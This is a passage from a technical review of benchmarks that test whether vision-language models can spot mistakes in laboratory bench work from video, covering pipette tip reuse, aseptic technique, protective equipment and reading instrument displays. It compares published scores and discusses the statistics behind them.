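| Predict the next step | 2.2 | 21.8 | 51.8 (GPT-5) | 27.0 (Qwen3-VL-235B) |
| Find the missing step | 19.3 | 45.6 | 26.8 (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27.2 (GLM-4.5V) |

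Finding the missing step is the only task in the table on which the students beat every model, and the models were not far above chance. The same models were excellent at putting steps in order, but much of that task can be done by logic alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.6% on it without any frames, because most procedures make sense in only one order. Logic doesn't help identify a missing step when all the candidate steps make sense.

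The missing-step test differs somewhat from watching someone forget a step, because Xu and colleagues removed the footage. The video jumps at the cut, whereas a forgetful worker carries on smoothly. The 32 frames per segment are also about a second and a half apart, so a short step could fall between them. Still, this test is the part of ExpVid closest to error detection, and the results are far worse than the recognition scores would suggest.

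More reasoning doesn't reliably help. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fine-grained average fell from 59.2% to 56.7%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose slightly. Xu and colleagues examined questions that Flash got right without thinking and wrong with it. In one, the video showed a person putting a syringe needle into a flask and then heating the flask. With thinking on, Flash reasoned that heating the flask first would be more efficient and gave that order as its answer. A model that made the same error while supervising lab work would report a seemingly better procedure instead of the one the worker followed.

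A model that recognises an object may still be unable to locate it precisely. *LabWorld* (2026), which describes a specialised system for turning videos of experiments into moving 3D reconstructions, measured how well several systems recovered the pipette's outline in ten pipetting videos. The score is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.156, while the specialised system averaged 0.501 and scored higher on all ten videos.

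With this measure, small shifts lower the score sharply when the object is thin. If the predicted outline has the right shape but is shifted sideways by a third of the pipette's width, the score falls to 0.5, and a shift of about three-quarters of the width reduces it to 0.15. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have had the pipette in roughly the right place. But on a shaft 1 cm wide, the larger shift is more than 7 mm, and an error of that size could confuse a tip that touched the bench with one that passed above it and stayed clean.

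## Whether models see movement or infer it from context

A model can answer "pipetting" from a still picture of a pipette over a tube. The answer is usually right, because people seldom hold a pipette over a tube for any other reason, but the model may not have used any information about movement. This is context guessing, which means answering from the text, the objects in view or general knowledge instead of from the movement shown.

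Earlier models had this problem too. *Paxion* (2023) tested three early video-language models. They were much better at detecting a wrong object in a description than a verb replaced by its opposite, and they performed close to chance on a task built from reversed videos. Zamani and Ziaeetabar report a similar gap for LaViLa, a model trained on millions of clips of people handling things. When picking the right caption for an egocentric video from alternatives that differed by one word, LaViLa scored 74% if the word was a noun and 47% if it was a verb.

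### Removing the movement from the test

One way to check whether a model is guessing is to remove part of the input and see whether its score falls. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tests a model on each question with blank frames, with one frame repeated, and with the full video. The blank-frame score measures how well the model can answer from the question and its options alone. The full-video score minus the single-frame score is the multiframe gain, the part of the accuracy that depends on combining several moments. Song and colleagues found no multiframe gain for ExpVid, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues.

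A second measure, the order gain, is the score with the full video minus the score with the same frames shuffled. Shuffling removes only the sequence, so a model that treats the frames as separate photographs scores the same either way. Some models receive a timestamp with each frame, so the shuffled frames must not keep their original timestamps, or the model could work out the true order.

On some tests, shuffling a video's frames barely changes a model's score. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames in videos of people showing emotions, and Qwen3-VL's score on one collection rose slightly, from 0.551 to 0.554. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell slightly. Specialised systems that use only the video scored much worse after shuffling, so the frame order contained useful information.

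*Moment-Video* (2026) used questions about very brief events to test how much models rely on frame order and how much on seeing the event itself. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of three open-weight models by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Removing the frames that showed the crucial event, on a smaller set of questions, lowered their scores by 7.7 to 15 points. The models depended more on seeing the event than on the order of the frames. A single frame may be enough to spot a tip resting on the bench, but without the order, a model can't tell whether the worker changed the tip before or after dipping it in the primers.

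The strictest control uses pairs of clips that look alike in every still frame. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 such pairs. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first clip and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions whose correct answers flip between the clips, and a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both clips. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 16, about 6%. A model that can't tell the clips apart and gives the same answers for both would get half the individual questions right but earn no credit for any pair.

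People solved 98.2% of the pairs, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 48.2%, GPT-5 46.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.6%. GPT-5 scored much higher on the individual questions, at 77.3%. Both leading models were worse at judging how an action was done, such as slowly or quickly, or gently or forcefully, than at identifying the action. Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.3% of the pairs about manner and GPT-5 solved 32.4%. This suggests they would have trouble checking bench work, where a protocol may call for gentle mixing.

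Li and colleagues gave the models one frame per second, which can miss the back-and-forth motion of a shaken cup. But low frame rates don't fully explain the models' errors, because extra frames or reasoning improved GPT-5's score by only 3.3 points. Newer models may do considerably better, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on the hard questions Song and colleagues assembled.

### LabProc, task by task

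*LabProc and Tacit* applies the same idea to laboratory footage, in tasks that rely less and less on single frames and text. It compares Claude Opus with Tacit, a video encoder with about 300 million parameters. Tacit turns each clip into a list of 1,024 numbers, which a simple classifier can use to sort or match clips, but it can't read or write. The first version of the benchmark uses YouTube videos and covers only organic purification, so it doesn't include pipetting of PCR mixtures.

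The table combines the scores on Tacit's model card (LabProc's *Tacit*) with one row from LabProc's code page. Tacit started from V-JEPA-2.1, a general video encoder made by Meta. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Chance | V-JEPA-2.1 | Tacit | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the physical state, from ten | 10 | 16.2 | 31.2 | 72.2 |
| Find the wrong transition, from four options, with text | 25 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 82.4 |
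| Put two clips in order | 50 | 43.9 | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| Tell states apart by sight | 50 | 50.2 | 57.8 | 73.9 |
| The same, movement only | – | 50.0 | 54.7 | – |
| Match clips by movement, "Hard" | 50 | 60.9 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| Match clips by movement, "Strict Hard" | 50 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 57.6 |

Claude Opus is far ahead of V-JEPA-2.1 at naming states, which mostly requires recognising what is in a picture and knowing the word for it. Its lead is smaller on the next three tasks with scores for both models. The high scores for finding the wrong transition probably depend a lot on the text, since V-JEPA-2.1 scored 75.3% before it was trained specifically on laboratory videos.

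In the matching tasks, a model gets three clips of the same nominal state and must match one to another. On the strictest version, Tacit leads by 9.1 points, a reversal that *LabProc and Tacit* presents as its main result.

### How Tacit learned from laboratory video

*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) describes how V-JEPA encoders learn without labels. A student network encodes the visible parts of a partly hidden clip, and a predictor estimates how a second network, the teacher, would represent the hidden parts. Training reduces the average absolute difference between the prediction and the teacher's representation. The encoder never has to reproduce pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail such as the glint on a flask.

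The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. In Tacit, each update sets them to 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the student's. Tacit's developers hid three-quarters of each clip, used movement to guide what to hide, and retrained only the last three of the encoder's 24 layers. The videos showed purification, PCR and Western blots, which detect proteins. The run took 28 minutes on one processor and cost about $1.30.

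There is some evidence that encoders like V-JEPA retain information about movement. If an encoder discards this information, the language model cannot recover it from the encoder's output. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of several encoders, without altering the encoders. Classifiers identified the direction of time with 80.8% accuracy from V-JEPA's output, compared with 65.3% for SigLIP, an encoder trained to match still images with text. For speed, the figures were 81.2% and 73.5%.

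According to *LabProc and Tacit*, the slow teacher and the movement-based hiding push the encoder to represent all moments of one state alike. This makes the state easier to recognise in a new video, but it also removes information about gradual change within the state, such as how far a liquid has boiled down.

The evidence is a score called Kendall's tau, which compares the order a model gives with the true order. It is the number of pairs of moments in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Perfect order scores 1, reversed order −1 and random order about 0. Tau fell from +0.048 for V-JEPA-2.1 to −0.062 for Tacit. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 52.4% to 46.9%. V-JEPA-2.1 was therefore already close to random at ordering moments within a state. The model card gives the drop as about 0.14, slightly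 more than the 0.11 difference between these scores, and warns users not to rely on Tacit for this purpose. An encoder with this weakness could recognise that a worker is mixing but would be poor at estimating how far the mixing has progressed.

### Is the reversal real?

The model card doesn't state how many items the strict test has, but the smallest test that could produce scores of 66.7%, 57.6% and 60.6% has 33. On a test of that size, Tacit would have got 22 items right, Claude Opus 19 and V-JEPA-2.1 20, so Tacit's 9.1-point lead over Claude Opus would be three items. The "Hard" scores are consistent with a 46-item test, with Tacit ahead by one item.

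With 33 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 80% for Tacit and 41% to 73% for Claude Opus. Coin flips would match or beat Tacit's score about 4% of the time and Claude's about 24% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from 14 points in Claude's favour to 32 in Tacit's.

Both models answered the same items, which can make a comparison more precise. At best, Tacit got everything right that Claude did, plus three more items. Even then, if the models were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same model by chance a quarter of the time. If the test had 66 items, the next size that fits the percentages, Tacit's lead would be six items, and the interval, assuming independent errors, would still include zero (−7 to +26 points).

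Other details could favour Tacit. The developers trained it for seven passes through the videos and released the version from the fourth. Their code includes scripts that score the version from each pass on every task. If they used those scores to choose which version to release, it will look better than it is. They also trained Tacit on purification videos, and it is unclear from the model card whether the test videos were among them.

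Neither the abstract nor the model card gives a version for "Claude Opus", a name Anthropic has used for several generations of models. The score therefore can't be assigned to any one of them, let alone taken as the limit of what a late-2026 model can do.

The difference between Claude Opus's scores on the strict items and the other hard items is more suggestive than its comparison with Tacit. If the 33 strict items are part of the 46 hard ones, Claude got 19 of the 33 right and 12 of the other 13. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The test is tiny and the pattern was found after the fact, but it is what one would expect if the stricter selection removed clues that Claude had been using instead of movement.

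### Familiar tools in unfamiliar uses

Another way to expose guessing is to film people using tools for something other than their usual purpose. *CREOLab* (Goto and Hasebe, 2026) has 13 such scenarios, drawn from examples collected from seven researchers at Toyota's central research laboratory. They include rolling a sheet of weighing paper into a funnel and using a micropipette to sow seeds too small for tweezers. These are sensible improvisations, but a model that relies on a tool's normal use will describe them wrongly.

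Goto and Hasebe filmed each scenario five times, starting with no decoys and adding one each time, up to four. Decoys are objects that the worker never uses, and they were chosen to fit the task, such as a laboratory balance near the weighing paper. The worker did the same thing in all five videos, so an accurate description of the action would stay the same. The 65 silent videos average 23 seconds and use harmless household substances in place of the chemicals.

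The models received seven frames from each six-second segment, except Llama 4, which received four. They described the segments and then condensed the descriptions into about three steps. The list of objects and their positions came from people in one condition and from the model itself in the other. Scores started at 100 and dropped for errors, such as 15 points for leaving out a critical step and 8 for adding an unnecessary one. The following averages are from repeated runs on the ten test scenarios.

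| | Human list, no decoys | Human list, four decoys | Model's list, no decoys | Model's list, four decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 35.6 |

Every model did worse with four decoys than with none, although Gemini's decline was small enough to be due to chance. With decoys present, GPT-5 described steps that never happened. In one scenario, the worker scoops a crystal into a dish and covers the dish with filter paper. GPT-5's typical description left out the covering even with no decoys. With three decoys, including a powder, it added a stirring step. With a balance as the fourth decoy, it added steps for operating the balance.

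A separate problem arose when GPT-5 had to name the objects itself. In a scenario where weighing paper separates metal samples, it called the paper "plastic film" in five runs and "adhesive film" in the other five. Nobody would use adhesive film as a separator, and the typical "adhesive film" description omitted the step of placing it between the samples.

The decoy effect varied a lot between scenarios, and 100 runs on ten scenarios are not 100 independent tests. A more cautious calculation, which treats each scenario as a single observation, still shows the effect. With human lists, each added decoy lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 points on average, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. With its own lists, the average drop was 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.9.

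The scores are less useful for comparing models, because each model also graded its own descriptions. Gemini may describe the videos more accurately, or it may grade more leniently. CREOLab also has no matching videos of the tools in normal use, so it measures the effect of the decoys much better than the effect of the improvisation.

The invented balance steps are the most worrying result for error detection. If a worker forgets to weigh a powder while the balance sits on the bench, a model that adds the weighing because the balance is there would record the missed step as done.

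### Separating what a model sees from what it concludes

A wrong verdict doesn't show whether the model missed a detail or perceived it and then reasoned badly. *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures with 12,000 school-level chemistry and biology questions about still images. It tested 18 models, varying how each question was presented.

In the most unusual variation, the model first describes the image without answering the question, then answers from its description alone. If it does better this way, it had extracted the necessary information but failed to use it when answering directly from the image. Kukreja and colleagues also had people label the images so that a model no longer had to decipher them. The table gives chemistry scores for two models.

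| Input, along with the question | GPT-5 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| Image | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| Own description and image | 72.4% | 63.6% |
| Own description, no image | 72.0% | 68.9% |
| Image with human labels | 79.1% | 74.6% |

GPT-5 scored about the same with the image as with its own description of it. Human labels raised its score 7.9 points above its score with the image, which roughly measures how much it lost by misreading pictures. It still got 20.9% of questions wrong with the labels, which suggests gaps in reasoning or knowledge.

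InternVL3-78B gained 6.5 points when it worked from its own description of the image alone, but only 1.2 when it also had the image, so an extra round of processing doesn't explain the gain. Telling the model to reason step by step from the image raised its score to 64.7%, still short of 68.9%. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have trouble passing visual information into their reasoning, a problem largely solved in the closed models they tested.

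People had checked that every question needed its image, but GPT-5 still answered 51.2% of the biology questions correctly without the images, about two-thirds of its score with them. Question writers therefore can't rely on careful human checking alone to ensure that a model needs the image.

The two-stage test would be easy to adapt to bench video. A model would describe a clip without judging it, then judge the description against the protocol. If the description mentions that the tip touched the bench but the model still judges the technique correct, the reasoning failed. If the description omits the touch, either the model failed to perceive it or the frames didn't show it. But CREOLab shows that descriptions can contain guesses, so a line like "the worker changes the tip" is weak evidence that the model saw the change unless someone checks it against the footage.

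### Why guessing hides errors

Context is a good guide to what workers normally do, and they usually do it correctly. Suppose a worker forgets a necessary tip change once in 20 times, and what a clip's blurred frames show is three times as likely if the worker kept the old tip as if they changed it. The odds of reuse are then 1 to 19 multiplied by 3, or 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. A model that gives the most likely answer will pass the clip as correct, which is the right choice if the aim is to be accurate as often as possible. It would report reuse only if what the frames show were more than 19 times as likely with an old tip as with a new one.

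If the evidence is never that strong, the model behaves like one that always answers "correct". It is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. Because it also raises no false alarms, it might look reliable in ordinary use.

A model needs the protocol to know what should happen, but providing it can strengthen the model's bias toward the expected answer. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) points out that in ordinary procedural videos, the expected answer matches the visible one, so accuracy can't show which one a model used. Its test rearranges cooking videos so that the two differ, for example by putting serving before cooking. A model that still gives the usual order has answered from expectation. Other trials pair the same prompt with black frames or an unrelated video, and the model should report that the action isn't there.

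Results from November 2026 suggest that the difference between seeing movement and inferring it from context matters for current models in the laboratory too. *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on images and videos of chemistry and found that they could follow the broad progress of an experiment. They had more trouble recognising fine-grained states and ordering the steps in clips about 50 seconds long. Broad progress is also the easiest of these to infer from the objects on a bench.

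A fair test for tip reuse would pair two clips with the same worker, bench, protocol and liquids, but with a tip change in only one. A model would get credit only if it both accepted the clip with the change and flagged the one without it. Because the context would be identical in both clips, the model couldn't use it to tell them apart.

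## Pipette handling and aseptic technique

This table lists six of the many ways a worker's hands can spoil a sample. All six are visible in principle, but the evidence stays in view longer for some than for others.

| Mistake | What the footage must show | How long the evidence lasts | Harmless action that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip reuse | A tip in one liquid, no tip change, then the same tip in another liquid | From the first dip to the second, sometimes minutes | Dispensing one mixture into a row of clean tubes |
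| Tip touches a surface | Contact between tip and surface | A fraction of a second | Hovering just above the bench |
| Tip drops or fits badly | A bare pipette, or a crooked tip | Seconds or longer | Ejecting a used tip |
| Hand passes over an open dish | An open dish with the hand directly above it | About a second | Reaching past the dish |
| Lid laid face up | Which side of the lid rests on the bench | As long as the lid lies there | Laying it face down |
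| Gloves not changed | Contact with something dirty, then clean work in the same gloves | Minutes | Changing gloves out of view |

Dropped tips are easier to detect than brief touches because the evidence stays visible. A tip that falls 20 cm is in the air for about 0.2 seconds, so sampling one frame per second would catch the fall only one time in five, but later frames can show the bare pipette and the tip on the bench. The model then has to determine whether the worker fits a fresh tip, which is harmless, or puts the fallen one back on. A badly fitted tip also stays visible, and one sharp frame may be enough to spot it.

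Whether a video can show that a hand passed over an open dish depends on the camera angle. If the camera is directly overhead, a hand that hides part of the dish must be above it. From any other angle, the hand may be between the camera and the dish without being above the dish.

Dish lids are difficult because they are usually transparent, with a rim less than a centimetre tall. In LSV's small copies, with a 60 cm field of view, the rim is at most 11 pixels tall. It may be easier to detect the hand turning the lid over than to tell which way up the lid lies. The model must also be given the laboratory's rule, since some people learn to set lids down with the inside facing up and others with the inside facing down.

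Glove changes take much longer than tip changes, so sparse frames are less likely to miss them. However, people often change gloves away from the bench, out of a fixed camera's view, and new gloves look just like the old ones.

### Why tip reuse is hard to prove

To detect that a pipette tip was reused when it should have been changed, a model has to link two dispensing events that may each look faultless, as in the PCR example at the start. It has to identify the first liquid, the second liquid, the failure to change the tip between them, and the rule that required a new one. If it got each of these right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right about 66% of the time.

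Showing that the tip wasn't changed is the hardest part, because it means ruling out a change at any point, but it doesn't require continuous footage. If the quickest possible tip change takes two seconds, a gap of less than two seconds can't hide one. One frame a second is then enough while the pipette is in clear view, as long as the model can recognise a change from a frame or two. But if the person wearing the camera looks away at a notebook for three seconds, the footage could miss a tip change.

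Counting tips is one way around such gaps. The PCR recipe described earlier has eight additions. If each needs a fresh tip and only seven tips are gone from the boxes at the end, the worker must have reused one. This check needs only clear pictures of the boxes before and after, so the video doesn't have to show the reuse. Models also did fairly well at counting objects in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. However, the check doesn't identify the contaminated liquid, and a worker can hide a reuse by throwing away an unused tip.

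Detecting tip reuse is much simpler with a pipetting robot because its program specifies every tip change, so software can check for reuse before the run begins. *AEGIS* (2026), a monitoring system for such robots, treats tip reuse as a fault in the written protocol and uses its camera for physical failures, such as a missing tip. Its object detector has nothing to mark when a tip is missing, so a separate rule catches those cases, which is possible because the program specifies when a tip should be there. A person pipetting by hand leaves no such record, so a model has to work out both the intended steps and the actual ones from the video.

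Robots also make badly fitted tips easier to detect. *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system for cell culture, checks for errors such as a missing tip, a tip that has fallen off or a dish lid left open. When a first model flags something unusual, a vision-language model compares the frame with a reference picture of that step done correctly. Differences from the reference are informative because a robot arm returns to nearly the same position each time, whereas two people fitting a tip correctly can look quite different.

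### LSV's pipette-mistake clips

LSV includes 246 short clips for testing whether models can detect errors in pipette handling. For each clip, the model must choose one of six answers:

- correct use
- a tip reused on different liquids
- a tip contaminated by touching a surface
- a tip dropped or released unexpectedly
- a tip of the wrong size or badly fitted
- another mistake, for when the model is sure something is wrong but no other option fits

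Hands over open dishes, misplaced lids and unchanged gloves have no options of their own.

Because the clips are short, the two dips in a reuse clip are close together. In a real session, several minutes and several other steps can separate them, so reuse is probably easier to detect in these clips than in practice.

The prompt also helps the model by describing the worker as a learner and listing common technique problems to look for. *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with four prompts that gave progressively more context, and both models detected anomalies more accurately as the context increased. A bench assistant could always use a prompt like LSV's, so the help is fair when testing one. But a score on these clips will probably overstate how many mistakes a model would notice if it were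 only asked to describe the video.

LSV's scoring program merges the five kinds of mistake into a single "error" class before it calculates balanced accuracy, precision and other measures. If the worker drops a tip and the model answers "reuse", the program counts the answer as a correctly detected error. The chance level for balanced accuracy is still 50%, even though five of the six options count as errors.

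Merging the classes can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the clips contained equal numbers of the four named mistakes, and a model caught every touch, drop and bad fit but never caught reuse. If it also passed 95% of the correct clips, it would have a seemingly good balanced accuracy of 85% but be useless for preventing cross-contamination between tubes. A coach that gives the wrong reason for a warning may also lead a novice to correct something that wasn't wrong.

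The clips' detailed labels let testers score each kind of error separately, but there are few clips of each kind. At 80% accuracy, 246 clips leave an uncertainty of about 5 points either way (the 95% confidence interval). If half the clips contained errors, divided equally among the five kinds, there would be about 25 of each, and the uncertainty for one kind would be about 16 points. The uncertainty in the overall score can also exceed 5 points, because balanced accuracy gives the rarer class as much weight as the more common one. If only 49 of the clips contained errors, the uncertainty at 80% would be more than 6 points.

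The model has to answer with a single word in capitals, so a model that adds an explanation may score badly even if it understood the clip. The clips are in folders named "correct" and "incorrect", and testers need to hide these names because some recent models work as agents that open files themselves.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a model's score on these clips. The model card for cong-lab's *LabOS-VLM-7B*, a small model trained on laboratory video, describes the model as validated on LSV and includes the commands for running the test, but gives no results. The LSV averages that Cong and colleagues published come from a different test, in which models list the errors in a video.

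The nearest published figures are for robots. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in a chemistry laboratory, scores detecting a failure and naming its type separately. Four open-weight models scored between 47% and 60% on detection, which is close to guessing if the question is a plain yes or no, and between 31% and 42% on naming the type. The best detector, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 59.5% on detection but only 35.9% on naming. All four were worse still at identifying when the failure happened, with scores from 5.6% to 13.8%. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and robots fail in different ways from people, but the gap between detecting and naming is a good reason not to treat a score that combines the two as evidence that a model can identify what went wrong.

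### Evidence from hospitals

Operating-room staff in sterile gowns and gloves may touch only sterile things, a rule much like those of aseptic technique at the bench. *MM-OR* (2025) is a collection of simulated robot-assisted knee replacements, filmed from several angles, with breaches of this rule labeled. Its baseline detector uses a model trained on the collection to list who is touching or holding what at each moment, based on video, sound and data from the robot. A simple rule then flags any contact between something sterile and something non-sterile.

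The detector's macro F1 was 0.550. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for breaches and the F1 for moments without one. Macro F1 can make a weak detector look better than it is. If 5% of moments contained a breach, a system that always output "no breach" would score about 0.49. If the detector's F1 for moments without a breach were 0.97, its F1 for breaches would be only 0.13. The rule is simple, so the list of contacts is probably the weak point. The model that produced the list had a macro F1 of 0.529 across all the relations it had to recognise.

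*Specialized Foundation Models for Intelligent Operating Rooms* (Özsoy, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on 23 operating-room tasks, one of which is to say whether a sterility breach is happening. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.249, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.215 and GPT-4o 0.180. Always giving each task's most common answer would average 0.191. A much smaller model that Özsoy and colleagues trained on a million similar questions averaged 0.559.

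These averages include tasks that have little to do with sterility, such as estimating distances, so they are weak evidence about sterility breaches. More relevantly, Özsoy and colleagues observed that general models can often explain what a sterility breach is but frequently invent answers when asked about sterility protocols in actual scenes. This suggests that the models have learned the rule but have trouble perceiving whether someone has broken it.

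All of those general models were released by mid-2025, and newer ones are better at video, but surgical video was still difficult for models in early 2026. *SUREON* (2026) has 340 questions about surgical video, filtered in several ways to remove those a model could answer without watching. No model scored above 53%, while expert surgeons scored 64.9%. The questions test surgical reasoning, so they measure general understanding of skilled handwork better than the ability to detect contamination.

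Operating-room results apply only roughly to the lab bench. A gowned arm brushing a table is much larger than a pipette tip and probably stays in contact for longer, but operating rooms are crowded and people often block the cameras. A system that can't reliably detect a person touching a table is unlikely to detect a pipette tip touching the bench, but a system that can might still miss the tip.

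Nursing offers a closer match. *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation* (Tanin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 365 complete recordings of nurses changing the dressing on a central line, a tube that leads into a large vein. The nurses worked on mannequins during an annual skills assessment at Houston Methodist Hospital. The marking form divides the procedure into 17 parts, each marked "met" or "not met", with notes on whether the nurse cleaned their hands and kept the technique sterile.

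The procedure includes a glove change like the one in the table of mistakes. The nurse removes the old dressing in ordinary gloves, cleans their hands and puts on sterile gloves for the clean work. On one completed form, the two rounds of hand cleaning took 44 and 29 seconds, so even one frame every ten seconds would capture both. It would be much harder to tell whether the nurse cleaned every part of both hands.

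Tanin and colleagues haven't reported any model's score on these videos. Their 95% figure is training accuracy on a different collection, in which eight surgeons practised tasks such as suturing. The nurses' labels may also include details missing from the recordings, because the assessors stood in the room and could see past a hand or an elbow that blocked the camera. A model could therefore be marked down for missing something the video didn't show.

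The choice of camera may be the most useful part of the study for laboratories. A camera with 1,280 by 720 pixels blurred the print on swab packets and kit labels, so the team chose a compact 4K camera, mounted above and in front of the worker and tilted 50 to 60 degrees downwards. It recorded 60 frames a second, enough to capture 18 frames of a 0.3-second touch, although most models would receive only a small fraction of them.

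### Coats, gloves and other protective equipment

Checking whether someone is wearing a lab coat is much easier than detecting a brief touch, because one frame can be enough. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested lab coat detection in an automated chemistry laboratory at the University of Liverpool, using still images from cameras in the room and two small open-weight models, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3. It did not test glove detection.

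The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked for a plain yes or no on whether the person was wearing a lab coat, LLaVA-Phi3 was right 74.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97.5% in the best arrangement, where the model answered three questions, including what the person was wearing, and a program searched its answers for words such as "white" and "coat". That search might work less well in a laboratory where people wear white shirts. On a harder set of images, with up to three people who sometimes blocked the camera's view, the model's accuracy fell to 82.8%.

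Even a system that is 97.5% accurate would be annoying in daily use. If it checked one properly dressed worker every minute for eight hours and was wrong 2.5% of the time, it would raise 12 false alarms. Requiring several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm would reduce these, unless the same shadow or camera angle caused all the failures. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues' system first warns the worker aloud, then messages other staff only if it still detects no coat after ten minutes.

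Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues generated 1,207 artificial images of laboratories to test models on a wider range of hazards (*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, 2026). Some images show missing eye protection, spills or other hazards, and the rest show safe scenes. Seven models had to decide whether each scene was hazardous, either from the image alone or from a written list of the objects, their condition and their arrangement. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models.

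| | All subjects, image | All subjects, written list | Biology, image | Biology, written list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

All four models did better with the written list than with the images. Hazards appear in 37.4% of the images, so answering "hazardous" every time would score 0.54, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from images. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the safety rules but have trouble working out from pixels how objects relate to each other. The lists may exaggerate the gap, though, because they include only the important objects and state their condition outright. About half of Claude's answers to the biology lists were in an invalid format, and its score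 on those lists excludes them.

Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage on the images because it had helped to choose them. It judged whether each one matched its intended scene, and the researchers discarded those it rejected. This filtering removed some of the images that Gemini would get wrong in the test. For example, it rejected an image that clearly showed torn gloves, as intended, because it missed the fine detail. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers also considered as a judge, made the opposite error, guessing from context that a scene was hazardous merely because it contained a biohazard waste container.

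Results for small models on real photographs were less encouraging. In a set of 21 photographs, 13 of which showed hazards, the basic versions of three small Qwen and Gemma models each detected only one of the 13 hazards, a sensitivity of 8%. This figure is very uncertain because the set is so small, and larger models might do far better.

These studies don't test whether a worker changed gloves when necessary. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues left gloves out, and Chakraborty and colleagues removed ten scenarios that a single image couldn't settle. A model that detects bare hands or a torn glove could still miss the error when a worker touches a door handle and goes straight back to an open culture dish in the same gloves.

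## Volumes, liquid levels and visible contamination

Suppose a worker sets a pipette to 10 µl but presses the plunger to the second stop before dipping the tip. Releasing the plunger then draws up more than 10 µl. A model could pass this step if it checks only the volume setting, or fail it if it checks how far the plunger moved or how full the tip is.

### The number on the pipette

A pipette's volume display is the easiest of the three to read. In *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments*, Joshi, Doloi and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model and a motor to set the volume on ordinary pipettes. A camera photographed the display, the model read the number, and a program had the motor turn the dial until the reading matched the target.

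Without the camera, the motor missed its target by 0.56 µl on average for settings between 20 and 100 µl, and by as much as 2.6 µl. With the camera, the display reached the target for every setting tested, to within the display's resolution. This typically took two or three rounds of correction and never more than five. The same prompt worked on pipettes from three manufacturers. The camera and its mount cost about $20, and each reading cost about $0.00025, or about 15 cents for ten minutes of readings taken once a second.

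The camera's position matters a great deal for reading the display. A 3D-printed mount held it at a fixed distance, which kept the digits in the same place. In bench video, the pipette turns and tilts, fingers cover the display, and the digits can be as little as 3 pixels high in LSV's small copies. Joshi and colleagues' conference abstract doesn't name the model or give the number of misreadings. Their set-up can tolerate some misreadings because each one usually just causes another round of correction, whereas a model watching a person may get only one clear view of the display.

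A model can read a pipette's digits correctly and still get the volume wrong. Many pipettes show three digits and mark the decimal place only by colour or a thin line. The digits 1-0-0 can mean 10 µl on one pipette and 100 µl on another, so the model also has to identify the pipette.

Two broader tests show how much harder it is for models to read a marked scale than a digital display. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on photographs of 26 kinds of instruments, including measuring cylinders. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on computer-generated phone pictures of solar installation and vehicle repair. Its tasks included reading the digital display on an angle gauge and reading a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch (about 3 mm).

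| Model | Digital display | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), photographs | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 (2025), photographs | 66.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), photographs | 80.2% | 21.9% |
| Average of 26 models (October 2026), generated pictures | 66% | 11% |
| Best model for each task (October 2026), generated pictures | 95% | 36% |

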